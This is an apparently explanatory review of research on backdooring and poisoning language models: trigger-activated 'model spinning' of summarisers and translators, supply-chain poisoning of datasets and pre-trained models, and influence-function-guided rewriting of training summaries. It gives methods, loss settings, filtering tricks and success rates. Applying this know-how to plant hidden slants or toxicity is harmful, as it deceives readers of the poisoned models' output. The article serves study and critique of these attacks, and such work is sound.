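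One remedy is a conversion table with a row for each token on one list and a column for each token on the other. If a token on the summariser's list corresponds to two tokens on the classifier's list, each of the two gets half of its probability. However, this averages the two tokens in a single position when they should occupy consecutive positions. The table also takes up around 14 gigabytes of memory for two lists of 50,000 tokens.

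Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's lighter method matches a token to only the first piece of its equivalent on the other list, and marks tokens without a match as unknown. It works better when the two lists share more tokens. RoBERTa's list includes 49,407 of the 50,257 tokens used by the text generator GPT-2, so very few are lost. As a check, they turned GPT-2 itself into a sentiment classifier, which needs no matching, and got similar results. The German–English translator shares only 23,283 of its 58,101 tokens with RoBERTa, and the Russian–English one shares 20,410 of 62,518. The classifier therefore misses much of the sentence, and both the translation and the slant are worse.

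Steering by gradient can work even when the two models' vocabularies overlap poorly. Tejaswi and colleagues used pairs of models that shared about half of their tokens, and gave the unmatched tokens an embedding of zero. Steering still beat generating four answers and keeping the best.

### Other ways round the obstacle

Pseudo-words are one of several solutions to the problem of picking a word. Another is to imitate the picking with a smooth formula. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes the best-known version. The program adds a random number to each logit, divides the results by a number called the temperature, and applies softmax. Suppose the random numbers for "poor", "steady" and "strong" are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.9. The logits of 1, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.5 and 1.9, so "strong" wins this draw. It gets 57% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and 99.9% at 0.1,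 where the result is almost a single real word. Over many draws, each word wins in proportion to its original probability.

Low temperatures bring the input close to real words but make the gradient erratic. The straight-through method gives the classifier the winning word itself and uses the smooth version only in the backward pass, to compute the gradient. The classifier therefore never receives an average of several words, but the gradient comes from a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the score.

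Averaged embeddings do more damage when the generator has to continue from them. *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* (2017) reports that feeding mixed embeddings back into a translation model made its later words deteriorate, even at a low temperature, so it adopts the straight-through method. *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) objects that a model trained on mixtures of words has to work with single words afterwards, and that the approximation gets worse as the vocabulary grows. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's pseudo-words go only to the classifier, so they seem to avoid the first problem but not the second.

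Reinforcement learning trains the model without passing a gradient through the classifier. The model writes a real text, the classifier scores it, and the program makes the words in it more probable in proportion to the score. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) includes a benign experiment of this kind, in which GPT-2 continued film reviews from their opening and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept the text fluent, which is roughly the role of the main-task losses in the attack.

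An update based on a single sampled word is noisy. If the model in the toy example writes "steady", which scores 0.5, the update raises the logit of "steady" by 0.29 and lowers the other two, even though "strong" is the best word of the three. The updates move all three logits in the right direction only when averaged over many draws, lowering "poor", raising "steady" a little and raising "strong" more. Subtracting a typical score from each reward reduces the noise, and most practical methods do something similar.

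*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) compared these approaches on the film-review task, using a language model with four billion weights. The straight-through method earned an average reward of 0.763 on new reviews, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, both forms of reinforcement learning, and 0.590 for plain Gumbel-softmax. Nel attributes the advantage to steadier gradients, and sketches a proof that Gumbel-softmax gradients never vary more than those of reinforcement learning. But the plain version's gradients had a measured variance of 68, compared with 0.05 for REINFORCE and 0.003 for straight-through. The straight-through method evidently did better than the plain version because it used real words in the forward pass. Nel's plain version also fed its soft words back into the generator, so the result is weaker evidence about pseudo-words that go only to a classifier.

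An attacker can use reinforcement learning without access to the classifier's weights, an advantage that these scores don't measure. It needs only a number for each text, which can come from a classifier on somebody else's server, a chatbot or a panel of paid readers. Every method that sends a gradient through the classifier needs the classifier's weights and some way of matching its tokens to the summariser's.

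## How well did classifier-guided training work, and where did it fail?

In their main experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the smaller BART to summarise BBC news, and to write positive summaries whenever an article contained the word "Bolshevik". They tested it on XSum's 11,332 test articles, which were not used in training. The spun model summarised each original article and a copy in which smart replace had replaced a name with the trigger. An ordinary BART also summarised the copy, to check how much the trigger changes the output by itself.

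The sentiment classifier rated 41.2% of the ordinary model's summaries as positive, compared with 65.3% of the spun model's summaries with the trigger and 40.3% without it. The ordinary model's ROUGE-1 score was 41.7, while the spun model scored 40.2 with the trigger and 41.9 without it. So on articles that didn't mention "Bolshevik", the two models scored nearly the same on both measures.

The positive-spin attack's gain of 24.1 percentage points fell far short of complete control. It cut the share of summaries that the classifier rated negative from 58.8% to 34.7%, a net conversion of about two in five of the summaries that weren't already positive. An attack in the opposite direction raised the negative share from 58.8% to 73.6%, which is 36% of the summaries that weren't already negative. By this measure the two directions were about equally hard, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov in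 2021 called positive spin the harder task because news leans negative.

The same method worked for other properties of the text:

| Attacker's test | Ordinary model passes | Spun model passes, with trigger | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | +24.1 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | +14.8 |
| Toxic in general | 31.3% | 48.9% | +17.6 |
| Insulting | 8.0% | 21.4% | +13.4 |
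| Supports "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | +28.8 |
| Supports "disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% | +38.3 |

The general toxicity attack lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.4 points on articles with the trigger, about as much as the positive slant did. The "success" attack lowered it by 2.9 points, and by 0.9 points on articles without the trigger. The largest gains are in the last two rows, but even there fewer than half of the summaries passed.

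The baseline in the toxicity row implies that almost a third of an ordinary model's summaries of BBC news are toxic, which is hard to believe. The classifier may be reacting to the crime and violence in the news. Whatever the reason, a toxic label from this classifier is weak evidence that a reader would find the summary abusive.

### One article, several slants

The summaries of the West Lothian election report illustrate these percentages. The ordinary model described the area as "home to some of the last remaining miners' communities in the country". The positive model placed the "strong sense of optimism about the future" on the banks of the wrong river. The negative model wrote that people there are "disappointed by what they see as a lack of progress" in mining. In the article, a Labour candidate does allude to a lack of progress under the Scottish government, but she wasn't talking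 about mining, and the article reports that the mines have closed.

The model with the "success" slant described the area as "one of the success stories of the victory of the Labour Party", although the article was written before the election and was about a seat that the Scottish National Party had last won by almost 17,000 votes. The "disaster" model wrote that voters were going to the polls "to elect a wrecking ball for disaster-hit devastation", which strings together disaster-related words without making sense.

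The "disaster" summary scored 28.6 on ROUGE-1, below the ordinary model's 32.1, so the gibberish did lower its score. But the summary with the imaginary Labour victory scored 37.0. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov print twelve spun summaries of the lion and West Lothian articles. Nine of them have a higher ROUGE-1 than the ordinary summary of the same article, and a tenth ties with it. These are only examples, and over the whole test set the spun models scored slightly lower.

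In the 2021 version, a different spun model summarised the same article. It described the area as home to "some of the most deprived communities in Scotland" without the trigger and "some of the country's biggest employers" with it. The input text supports neither description.

### Other kinds of text

Results varied a great deal between datasets. All the models below had a positive slant:

| Dataset | Positive, ordinary model | Positive, spun, no trigger | Positive, spun, with trigger | Change in ROUGE-1 with trigger |
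|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | −1.5 |
| SAMSum (chat messages) | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | −1.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | −1.3 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | −3.7 |
| BIGPATENT (US patents) | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | −0.2 |

On Newsroom the attack largely failed. It raised positivity by 2.5 points and had the largest loss of ROUGE in the table. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't explain the differences. For CNN/DailyMail, one likely cause is that its summaries stay close to the article's wording. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) calls the output of models trained on it "near-extractive", in contrast to the freer wording of models trained on XSum. A model that mostly copies sentences has less room to slant a summary through its choice of words.

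The XSum model also trained for 200,000 steps and the Newsroom model for 100,000, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the text. At four articles per step, 100,000 steps cover less than half of Newsroom's 995,041 training articles.

On patents, the training also changed the tone of summaries when the trigger name was absent, which the seemingly successful results with the trigger don't show. The share of positive summaries without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, probably because the fourth term of the loss rewards the opposite tone whenever the trigger is absent. Most patent summaries were positive to begin with, so this term could turn many of them negative. Of the 47-point gap between the positive shares with and without the trigger, 39 points come from making summaries of ordinary patents less positive and only 8 from making the triggered ones more positive. Anyone who compared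 the model's tone with that of an ordinary summariser would notice, but a developer who checked only ROUGE-1 probably wouldn't, because it fell by just 0.7 without the trigger.

It is also unclear what counts as a "positive" patent summary. The classifier was trained on Yelp reviews, so its score for a description of a medical device may have little to do with praise.

### Free text and translation

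The highest scores came from GPT-2, which continues a text and so has no source article to contradict. Perplexity, the usual quality measure here, reflects how well a model predicts the next word of real text (lower is better). With the trigger, the share of positive continuations rose from 48.3% to 94.4%, while perplexity rose from 26.3 to 29.4. Without the trigger, the share of positive continuations fell to 34.8%, a shift also seen with the patents.

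The two continuations that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov print contain the word "fantastic" seven times. In one, the South African president calls a killing "horrific" and adds that the country "has fantastic protection measures", though the wording could also mean that the killing has them. In the other, the people of Scotland are promised fantastic food and fantastic jobs. A classifier would mark both as positive, but most readers would probably conclude that the model had malfunctioned.

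Quality scores fell most in translation. The standard measure there is BLEU, which counts runs of one to four words that match a human translation. The German–English model gained 22.4 points on the attacker's test, from 31.2% to 53.6%, but its BLEU on sentences with the trigger fell by 7.3, from 39.4 to 32.1. The Russian–English model gained 13.6 points and lost 4.5 of its 29.7 BLEU. The German–English model lost about 19% of its quality score, compared with about 4% for the XSum summariser.

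In one example, the lion in the human summary of the lion story became a "disgraced lion" after the summary was translated into another language and back. An added adjective might be acceptable in a summary but is a mistake in a translation, which fits the argument that translation leaves less room for slant. But the inputs were short, the trigger replaced words at random, and the translators shared fewer than half of their tokens with the classifier. Any of these may have caused some of the damage.

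### Fifteen names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained fifteen positive summarisers with fifteen different triggers, from common words to comic names that don't occur in the news. The gains fall into two groups with nothing in between:

| Gain in positive summaries | Triggers | Loss of ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6 to 29.5 points | Mozilla, Mercedes, Michael, Twitter, Marsha Mellow, Bale Group, Mark De Man, Sal Manilla | 1.5 to 2.4 |
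| 8.4 to 11.3 points | Minsky, Westminster Bank, Prime Minister, Crystal Palace, United Nations, Studebaker, David Attenborough | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Some of the loss comes from inserting the trigger, not from the slant. In the 2021 version, which reports the same set of experiments, replacing a random word with a trigger lowered an unattacked model's ROUGE-1 by about 0.6, so the weaker slants themselves added almost nothing to the loss.

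How common a name is doesn't explain the split. "Mozilla" and "Studebaker" are both rare in XSum, but one is at the top of the list and the other near the bottom. All three popular word pairs did badly, but the pair "Bale Group" did well. The paper offers no explanation.

The trigger names may not explain why some models slanted their summaries more than others. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the "Twitter" model for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000, its share of positive summaries dropped from 69% to 49%, and its ROUGE-1 with the trigger rose from 39.3 to 41.8. This moved it from the strongly slanted group to the weakly slanted one, with the same name. The change suggests that training can settle into either of two compromises between summarising and slanting, depending on chance or timing. The tables give only one result per trigger, so they don't show how much a second run with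 the same name would differ.

### The price of slant

Two settings of the loss control the trade-off. The first, $a$, is the share of the weight given to summarising, and the second, $c$, shrinks the last two terms, which are the compensating ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried 42 combinations, and these eight show the pattern. "Automatic" means the multiple gradient descent algorithm chose $a$.

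| $a$ | $c$ | ROUGE-1, no trigger | ROUGE-1, trigger | Positive, no trigger | Positive, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 23.2% | 61.2% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 40.8 | 33.7 | 23.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 41.8 | 38.0 | 40.6% | 73.6% |
| 0.95 | 16 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 40.8% | 54.4% |
| automatic | 4 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| automatic | 8 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 41.0% | 55.8% |
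| automatic | ∞ (terms off) | 41.5 | 1.8 | 40.8% | 99.5% |

With $a$ at 0.99 and $c$ at 4, the classifier has so little weight that the summaries have practically no slant. With $a$ at 0.3, the slant is strong but the summaries get worse. With $c$ at 1, the compensating terms have their full weight, and the summaries of ordinary articles become markedly gloomy, much as the patent summaries did.

The last row, where the compensating terms are off, is the most informative. At all seven settings of $a$, the classifier rated between 99.5% and 100% of the outputs as positive, but ROUGE-1 was between 0 and 1.8, so the outputs had almost no words in common with the human summaries. Text can therefore pass the classifier nearly every time and still be useless as a summary. The same models worked normally on articles without the trigger.

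The table also suggests that luck plays a part. Raising $c$ weakens the compensating terms, so it should increase the slant, but raising it from 8 to 16 at $a = 0.95$ cut the positive share from 73.6% to 54.4%. With the automatic choice, raising it from 4 to 8 cut the share from 65.3% to 55.8%. If neighbouring settings can differ by ten or twenty points in the wrong direction, the headline gain of 24.1 points has a wide margin of error, which nobody has measured.

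This also makes the test of a bigger model hard to interpret. The larger BART, with 406 million weights, went from 41.2% to 61.0% positive, a gain of 19.8 points, compared with 24.6 for the smaller model in the same comparison. It also lost more ROUGE-1 with the trigger (2.2 points against 1.5), though from a higher starting point. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that newer and bigger models would give even better results. In their figures, the larger model's slant increased slightly less, but two models are too few to show a trend. In the 2021 version, the larger model reached only 51% positive.

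### Why some summaries resist

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say some triggered articles still got negative summaries because the text was too bleak to summarise positively or because of the trigger's position. An attacker could train the model for a trigger in a fixed position, but can't rely on the trigger appearing there.

In a separate experiment, *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) showed how much a trigger's position can matter. A backdoor planted in a translator made it produce a fixed extremist sentence when a name appeared in the input. The best version worked almost every time when the name came at the start of the input, but less than half the time when it came at the end. That backdoor is cruder than a slant, so the exact figures don't carry over. News articles are also much longer than sentences, and BART read at most 512 tokens in these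 experiments, so a name that first appears after that point can't trigger anything.

The paper doesn't break down the failures by reason. A breakdown would be useful because better training could reduce the failures due to position but couldn't make a summary of a fatal accident positive. The 2021 version also reports that some outputs were ungrammatical strings of positive words unrelated to the article. These pass the attacker's test, so they are among the successes in the tables.

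### How far to trust the measurements

The same classifier trained the summariser and scored its summaries. The test articles were new, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but it had 200,000 steps to learn what this particular classifier rewards. Some of that will be real positivity and some will be quirks of the classifier, and the tables don't distinguish between them.

Research that steers text with classifiers for benign purposes also shows why the guiding classifier's score is not enough to judge the result. *Mix and Match* (2022) calls high accuracy on the guiding classifier "natural" and adds results from outside classifiers for a fairer comparison. In early trials reported in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021), the text quickly satisfied the classifiers but was not fluent. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language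 Models* (2022) also uses human judges because all of its automatic measures are themselves models and may be biased.

The gap between classifier scores and actual results is widest in a more recent experiment. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) describes using a reasonably accurate classifier to steer a text generator towards a strict format. The average score rose from 0.4 to 0.6, not far from the rise on XSum, but the share of texts that obeyed the format, which a program can check, hardly changed. Sentiment is more forgiving than a format that one missing bracket can break, since a single cheerful adjective can make a sentence more positive. The spun summaries therefore probably did become more positive, as the printed examples suggest, though how much more is uncertain.

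Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's GPT-2 experiments incidentally give an idea of how uncertain the sentiment scores are. The experiments used two classifiers trained on the same Yelp reviews. One rated the unattacked model's text 48.3% positive, and the other rated it 39.6%. That difference of nearly nine points is about as large as the whole effect of the weaker triggers.

The other half of the claim, that the summaries stay accurate, depends on ROUGE, which doesn't measure truth. The reported score is also an average, so it can hide a few very bad summaries. A loss of 1.5 points from 41.7 could mean that every summary got slightly worse, or that one in 28 turned into a string of happy words with a score of zero and the rest didn't change. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but the paper doesn't report how the losses were spread. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect,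 Unlearn, Restore*, likewise warn that a high ROUGE score isn't enough to show that a poisoned summariser behaves normally again.

None of the experiments involved human readers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave to future work whether people believe spun text or find it persuasive. Even the simpler question of whether people would call the summaries positive and accurate is unanswered. A study of accuracy would need an ordinary model for comparison, because unattacked summarisers also make many mistakes on XSum. It would also need a good number of readers per summary, because Durmus and colleagues found that people agreed less about the faithfulness of XSum summaries than about that of more literal ones.

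### Later tests with other judges

No one seems to have published a replication of classifier-guided spinning. Later work has mostly studied other ways of planting a slant. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares several methods on the chatbot Llama 2, but not training against a classifier. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, used outside judges for sentiment and toxicity, but they altered the training summaries directly instead of guiding the training with a classifier.

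*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), a study of steering vectors, provides the closest thing to an independent check on slanted summaries. The researchers ran 100 pairs of positive and negative texts through a model, averaged the numbers inside the network for each group, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one to get a steering vector for sentiment. Adding this vector while the model writes a summary makes the summary more positive, and subtracting it makes the summary more negative. The method needs no training or trigger, and sentiment is measured with a word list and a separate classifier, neither of which is used to make the vector.

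Classifier-guided training worked on thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. With the smallest Llama model and news articles, average sentiment rose from −0.08, roughly neutral, to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. An ordinary instruction to stress the optimistic side produced a score of 0.27. On an eight-billion-weight Llama, the word list and the classifier gave similar scores throughout, so the change wasn't an artefact of one scoring method.

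At strengths above 2, however, the models began to invent facts that suited the tone, such as happy events that were not in the article. At even higher strengths, they just repeated a few words. Steering sentiment caused more invention than steering readability, and larger models were less affected than smaller ones. The spinning experiments showed the same progression, from a change of emphasis to the Labour victory and then to the "disaster-hit devastation". Steering involved no classifier that the model could fool, which makes it more likely that false statements are a general result of pushing a summary's tone too far, and not specific to pseudo-words. The eight-billion-weight model's ROUGE scores held steady up to a strength of about 1.5 in either direction and then declined, so they again did not reveal a moderate slant.

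## What happens when someone else trains on poisoned summaries or a poisoned model?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker trained every spun model from start to finish. In a supply-chain attack, the victim does the last part of the training, on their own machines and partly or wholly on clean data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three versions, in which the victim trained on a poisoned dataset, fine-tuned a poisoned pre-trained model, or kept training a finished summariser that was already slanted. Each time, some of the slant reached the victim's model, but at most about half of it.

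### Writing slanted summaries in bulk

The attacker needed the classifier because they started without any slanted summaries to train on. Once they have a spun model, they can use it to generate as many as they like. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the trigger into XSum's 204,045 training articles and had the spun model summarise them. They kept a summary only if it scored at least 30 on ROUGE-1 against the human summary and the sentiment classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being positive. They added the remaining 79,960 article-summary pairs to the original dataset, so each of these articles is in the victim's data twice, once with its human summary and once with the trigger and a slanted summary.

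The sentiment threshold removes the articles on which spinning failed. The ROUGE threshold removes strings of positive words that pass the sentiment test but would look odd to anyone who opened the file. The ROUGE threshold doesn't remove false statements, though. The summary that wrongly placed West Lothian on the banks of the Clyde scored 37.3, so a training summary with a similar mistake would have passed easily.

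The poisoned pairs make up 28% of the enlarged dataset, a far larger share than in earlier attacks on other kinds of model. Wallace and colleagues needed 50 examples out of more than 67,000, and Wang and colleagues could succeed with 0.02%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report results only for 28%, so it is unclear how far an attacker could reduce the share.

The dataset would also look strange. The trigger was "Bolshevik", so more than a quarter of the supposedly recent BBC news articles would mention Bolsheviks. A company's name would look less odd as a trigger but appear just as often. The summaries would be noticeably more positive too. If about 40% of the original summaries are positive, as the ordinary model's are, adding 79,960 positive ones would raise the share to about 57%.

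### The three routes compared

The first row of the table shows the spun model from the main experiment, with no victim involved. An ordinary model's summaries are 41.2% positive.

| What the victim does | Positive, with trigger | Gain in points | Change in ROUGE-1 with trigger | Positive, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the spun model as it is | 65.3% | +24.1 | −1.5 | 40.3% |
| Trains on the poisoned dataset | 53.7% | +12.5 | −1.1 | 43.3% |
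| Fine-tunes a poisoned pre-trained model | 47.6% | +6.4 | −3.6 | 40.8% |
| Fine-tunes a spun summariser on clean data | 44.8% | +3.6 | −0.3 | 41.0% |

The poisoned dataset worked best, but the resulting model gave positive summaries of articles with the trigger only 53.7% of the time. That is odd, because nearly every article with the trigger in the victim's data has a positive summary, so a model that had fully learned the pattern would produce positive summaries almost every time.

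The filter probably explains part of the shortfall. It discards articles that the spun model couldn't summarise positively, so the victim's model trains on few examples of a very bleak article with a positive summary, but the test set has many bleak articles. Many of the summaries that pass the filter would also have been positive without the attack. The ordinary model produces positive summaries 41.2% of the time and the spun model 65.3%, so at a rough estimate three in five of the poisoned pairs contain no slant to learn from.

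Poisoning the dataset also raised the share of positive summaries for articles without the trigger by 2.1 percentage points. One would expect a small increase like this from adding so many positive summaries. The other two routes slightly lowered the share.

Poisoning a pre-trained model is harder, because the model can't summarise yet and the attacker doesn't know which dataset the victim will use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took a clean BART and continued its pre-training on a different news collection, CC-News, with the sentiment classifier added. The ordinary pre-training loss counts only the blanked-out words, so the attacker has to restrict the classifier to the same positions. If the classifier scores the whole output, the model can score well with text unrelated to the original, and it quickly degenerates. The drawback of this restriction is that the classifier has only a handful of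 filled-in words to score, with little context.

The victim then fine-tuned this model on clean XSum. Quite surprisingly, 6.4 points of slant survived, even though the attacker had finished with the model before it had produced any summaries. But this route reduced quality the most, lowering ROUGE-1 by more than half a point for each point of positivity gained, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the other two routes.

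In the last route, the victim took a summariser with a positive slant and trained it on clean XSum articles for another 50,000 steps, which at four articles per step is just short of one pass through the data. This removed about 85% of the slant. The paper calls these steps epochs, but an epoch is normally a pass through the whole dataset, and 50,000 of those would take years.

The remaining difference is probably not just due to which articles were in the test set. With 11,332 articles, chance would rarely produce a difference of much more than one point. But the table again has only one training run for each route, so an attacker might do somewhat better or worse in another run.

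### Why clean training weakens a slant

A poisoned dataset supplies slanted examples throughout the victim's training, whereas a poisoned model was trained on them only beforehand. The victim then trains that model with only the ordinary loss, which rewards matching the words of the human summary.

This doesn't fully explain the loss of slant, because "Bolshevik" is rare in the news, so hardly any clean articles train the model on how to respond to the trigger. The slant probably fades because the weights that make a summary cheerful when the trigger is present also help to write all the other summaries, and each clean training step changes them a little. The attacker's training balanced two losses, and clean training drops the one for slant, so nothing keeps the weights where the attacker left them.

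A common name should be a worse trigger for the attacker in this respect. If the trigger were "Mercedes", the victim's clean data would include real articles about Mercedes with unslanted summaries, and training on them would push the model away from the slant. Real articles in a poisoned dataset would likewise counteract the planted ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the three routes with a trigger that avoids this problem.

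Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test of longer training showed that a slant can also fade when no victim is involved and the classifier is still part of the training.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Asking a chatbot to write slanted summaries is now easier than training a spun model to produce them. In their 2024 experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh had a language model rewrite some of the summaries in a training set, then trained summarisers on the result. Unlike model spinning, their attack used no trigger, so it aimed to change how the victim's model summarises everything.

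Without a trigger, unaltered examples about the same kinds of article can counteract the poisoned ones. An attacker who can alter only a few hundred summaries would want to pick those that most affect the trained model. Thota and Nilizadeh used influence functions to choose them.

An influence function estimates how much one training example affects what the model does on another text. Measuring this directly would require removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the results, so testing 2,000 examples one by one would take 2,000 retrainings. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Several methods exist, and *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) describes their common goal as "forecasting the change in the prediction on a test example" when a training example gets more or less weight.

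Suppose that training has found the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $N$ examples. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the loss of one of them, $z_k$. The lowest point moves slightly, and to a first approximation the model's weights move by

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z_k)$$

Here $-\nabla L(z_k)$, the negative gradient of the example's loss, is the direction in which the example pulls the weights. $H$ is the Hessian, which records how steeply the average loss curves upwards in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the pull into a change in the weights. The same pull moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but only slightly where it curves steeply, because there the other examples hold the weights in place.

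Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a test text, and dividing by $\varepsilon$, gives the influence score:

$$I(z_{test}, z_k) = -\nabla L(z_{test})^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_k)$$

A negative score means that more weight on the training example would lower the loss on the test text, so the example helps. A positive score means that it does harm. (Some papers define the score for a quantity that should go up, and then the signs are the other way round.)

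Suppose a model has two weights, the average loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and the test text has a gradient of (1, 1). A training example with a gradient of (2, 0) has an influence of −2/4, or −0.5, and one with a gradient of (0, 2) has an influence of −2. The two gradients are the same size and both examples lower the test loss, but the second has four times the influence because the loss curves less along the second weight. If there are 2,000 training examples, deleting the second one should raise the test loss by 2/2000, or 0.001.

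The calculation needs shortcuts on real models because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which comes to about 20 quadrillion entries for the smaller BART. Thota and Nilizadeh used a method inspired by DataInf, which avoids inverting the full Hessian. They later reported that DataInf takes less than an hour on one graphics card for a summariser with 400 million weights.

### The 2024 experiments

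The attacker fine-tunes a summariser on clean data, computes influence scores for the training examples, replaces the summaries of the most influential examples without changing the articles, and fine-tunes a model on the altered set.

Thota and Nilizadeh did this with three sequence-to-sequence models, BART-Large, T5-Small and Pegasus-Large. They used two datasets, MultiNews, where each summary covers two to ten news articles on the same story, and Multi-XScience, which consists of scientific abstracts. They randomly chose 2,000 training examples from each dataset and poisoned 50 to 1,000 of those 2,000 (2.5% to 50%).

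The replacement summaries were either contrastive, meaning they reversed the sentiment of the original, or toxic. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the contrastive summaries, and GPT-2 wrote the toxic ones because it predates the safeguards that might make a newer model refuse.

The paper prints a poisoned example of each kind, based on a report that US unemployment had fallen to 8.2%. In the contrastive version, unemployment has risen to 8.2%, and a blogger's verdict on the job figures has changed from "Bad number" to "Good number". The rewriting is clumsy, since a later sentence still refers to "the decline in the unemployment rate". The toxic version leaves most of the report unchanged but ends by blaming minorities and women for being lazy.

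Thota and Nilizadeh measured the effect by matching the sentences of each new summary with sentences in the source and using a sentiment classifier to check whether the tone had flipped. They found slight changes with 5% contrastive poison and a strong skew in all three models with 30%. T5 was the most resistant.

Their most detailed figures come from a test of whether the poison works when the victim trains a different model from the one the attacker used to pick the examples. In the rows below, the attacker picked the examples with BART and the victim trained T5.

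| Poison and dataset | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MultiNews | 23.5% inverted | 80.4% | 88.5% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Contrastive, Multi-XScience | 8.7% | 58.5% | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Toxic, MultiNews | 4.8% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| Toxic, Multi-XScience | 1.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 63.5% | 83.5% |

Thota and Nilizadeh report a difference of 5 to 10% between models, so an attacker doesn't need to know which summariser the victim will train. Contrastive poison had less effect on the scientific abstracts than on the news, perhaps because the abstracts contain less sentiment to reverse.

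The toxic rows count reversals of sentiment, although reversing sentiment was not the main purpose of the toxic summaries. Thota and Nilizadeh also measured toxicity with Google's Perspective API, which scores text for abuse from 0 to 1. The planted summaries averaged 0.68, and at poisoning rates of 15% and above, the victim models' summaries averaged between 0.5 and 0.7.

These effects are surprisingly large. If one training summary in five is contrastive and nothing in the article indicates which, a model that has learned the proportions should give a contrastive summary a probability of about 20%. Summarisers usually write the most likely words, so the share of contrastive summaries should be even lower, but it was 80%. The toxicity scores are also higher than expected, with 15% poison producing summaries almost as toxic as the poison itself. This may be because the poisoned examples were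 chosen for their influence, but the paper doesn't test that by comparing them with randomly chosen examples. The measure may also exaggerate the effect, because it checks sentences while the table counts whole summaries, and a long summary has many chances to contain a flipped sentence.

### What the poisoned models wrote

One of the test stories is about thieves who took rare books worth more than 2 million (the summaries don't give a currency) from a warehouse near Heathrow. After training on 10% contrastive poison, a model began its summary with "Thieves have not stolen more than 2 million worth of books". It also wrote that they had not cut holes in the roof, used ropes or driven the books away in a van. Near the end, the summary includes a quotation that "one dealer does not tell Sky News".

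This model has learned to put "not" into sentences, which is a crude imitation of reversing the sentiment. The result isn't spin like the lion summaries, each of which was at least arguable. Every reader who knows the story would see that the summary is wrong, and most others would see that something is wrong with it. Its ROUGE score would drop only slightly, since each "not" adds a single unmatched word.

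The 2026 paper has a more fluent example, again with 10% of MultiNews poisoned. The article reports a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Turkey that killed at least 47 people and forced thousands to spend the night outdoors in freezing weather. The poisoned model wrote that a "minor earthquake" had brought "positive developments" and that thousands were enjoying "outdoor camping experiences". This is closer to what a propagandist would want, but it is entirely false. A spun model can write an ordinary summary when no cheerful one is available, whereas a model that has learned to invert everything will invert even a disaster.

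### Does it matter which examples the attacker picks?

Picking examples by influence is the novel part of the 2024 attack, and later research gives it some indirect support. But an influence score predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight. Thota and Nilizadeh instead changed the summaries of the examples they picked, and the formula doesn't predict the effect of that.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared changing the weight of influential training examples with rewriting their answers. They fine-tuned four chatbot-type models with one to seven billion parameters, trying to make them better or worse at declining unanswerable questions. The changes covered 2.5% of the training examples. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples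 had a clear effect in the intended direction, and a larger one than rewriting answers at random. So a high influence score can identify an example worth rewriting even if it doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting it.

The result may not hold for summaries. Luo and colleagues measured influence on the specific behaviour they wanted to change, using 300 questions that illustrate it. In the 2024 attack, influence was measured on a general test set, which shows how much an example matters for summarising but not how much it affects sentiment or toxicity.

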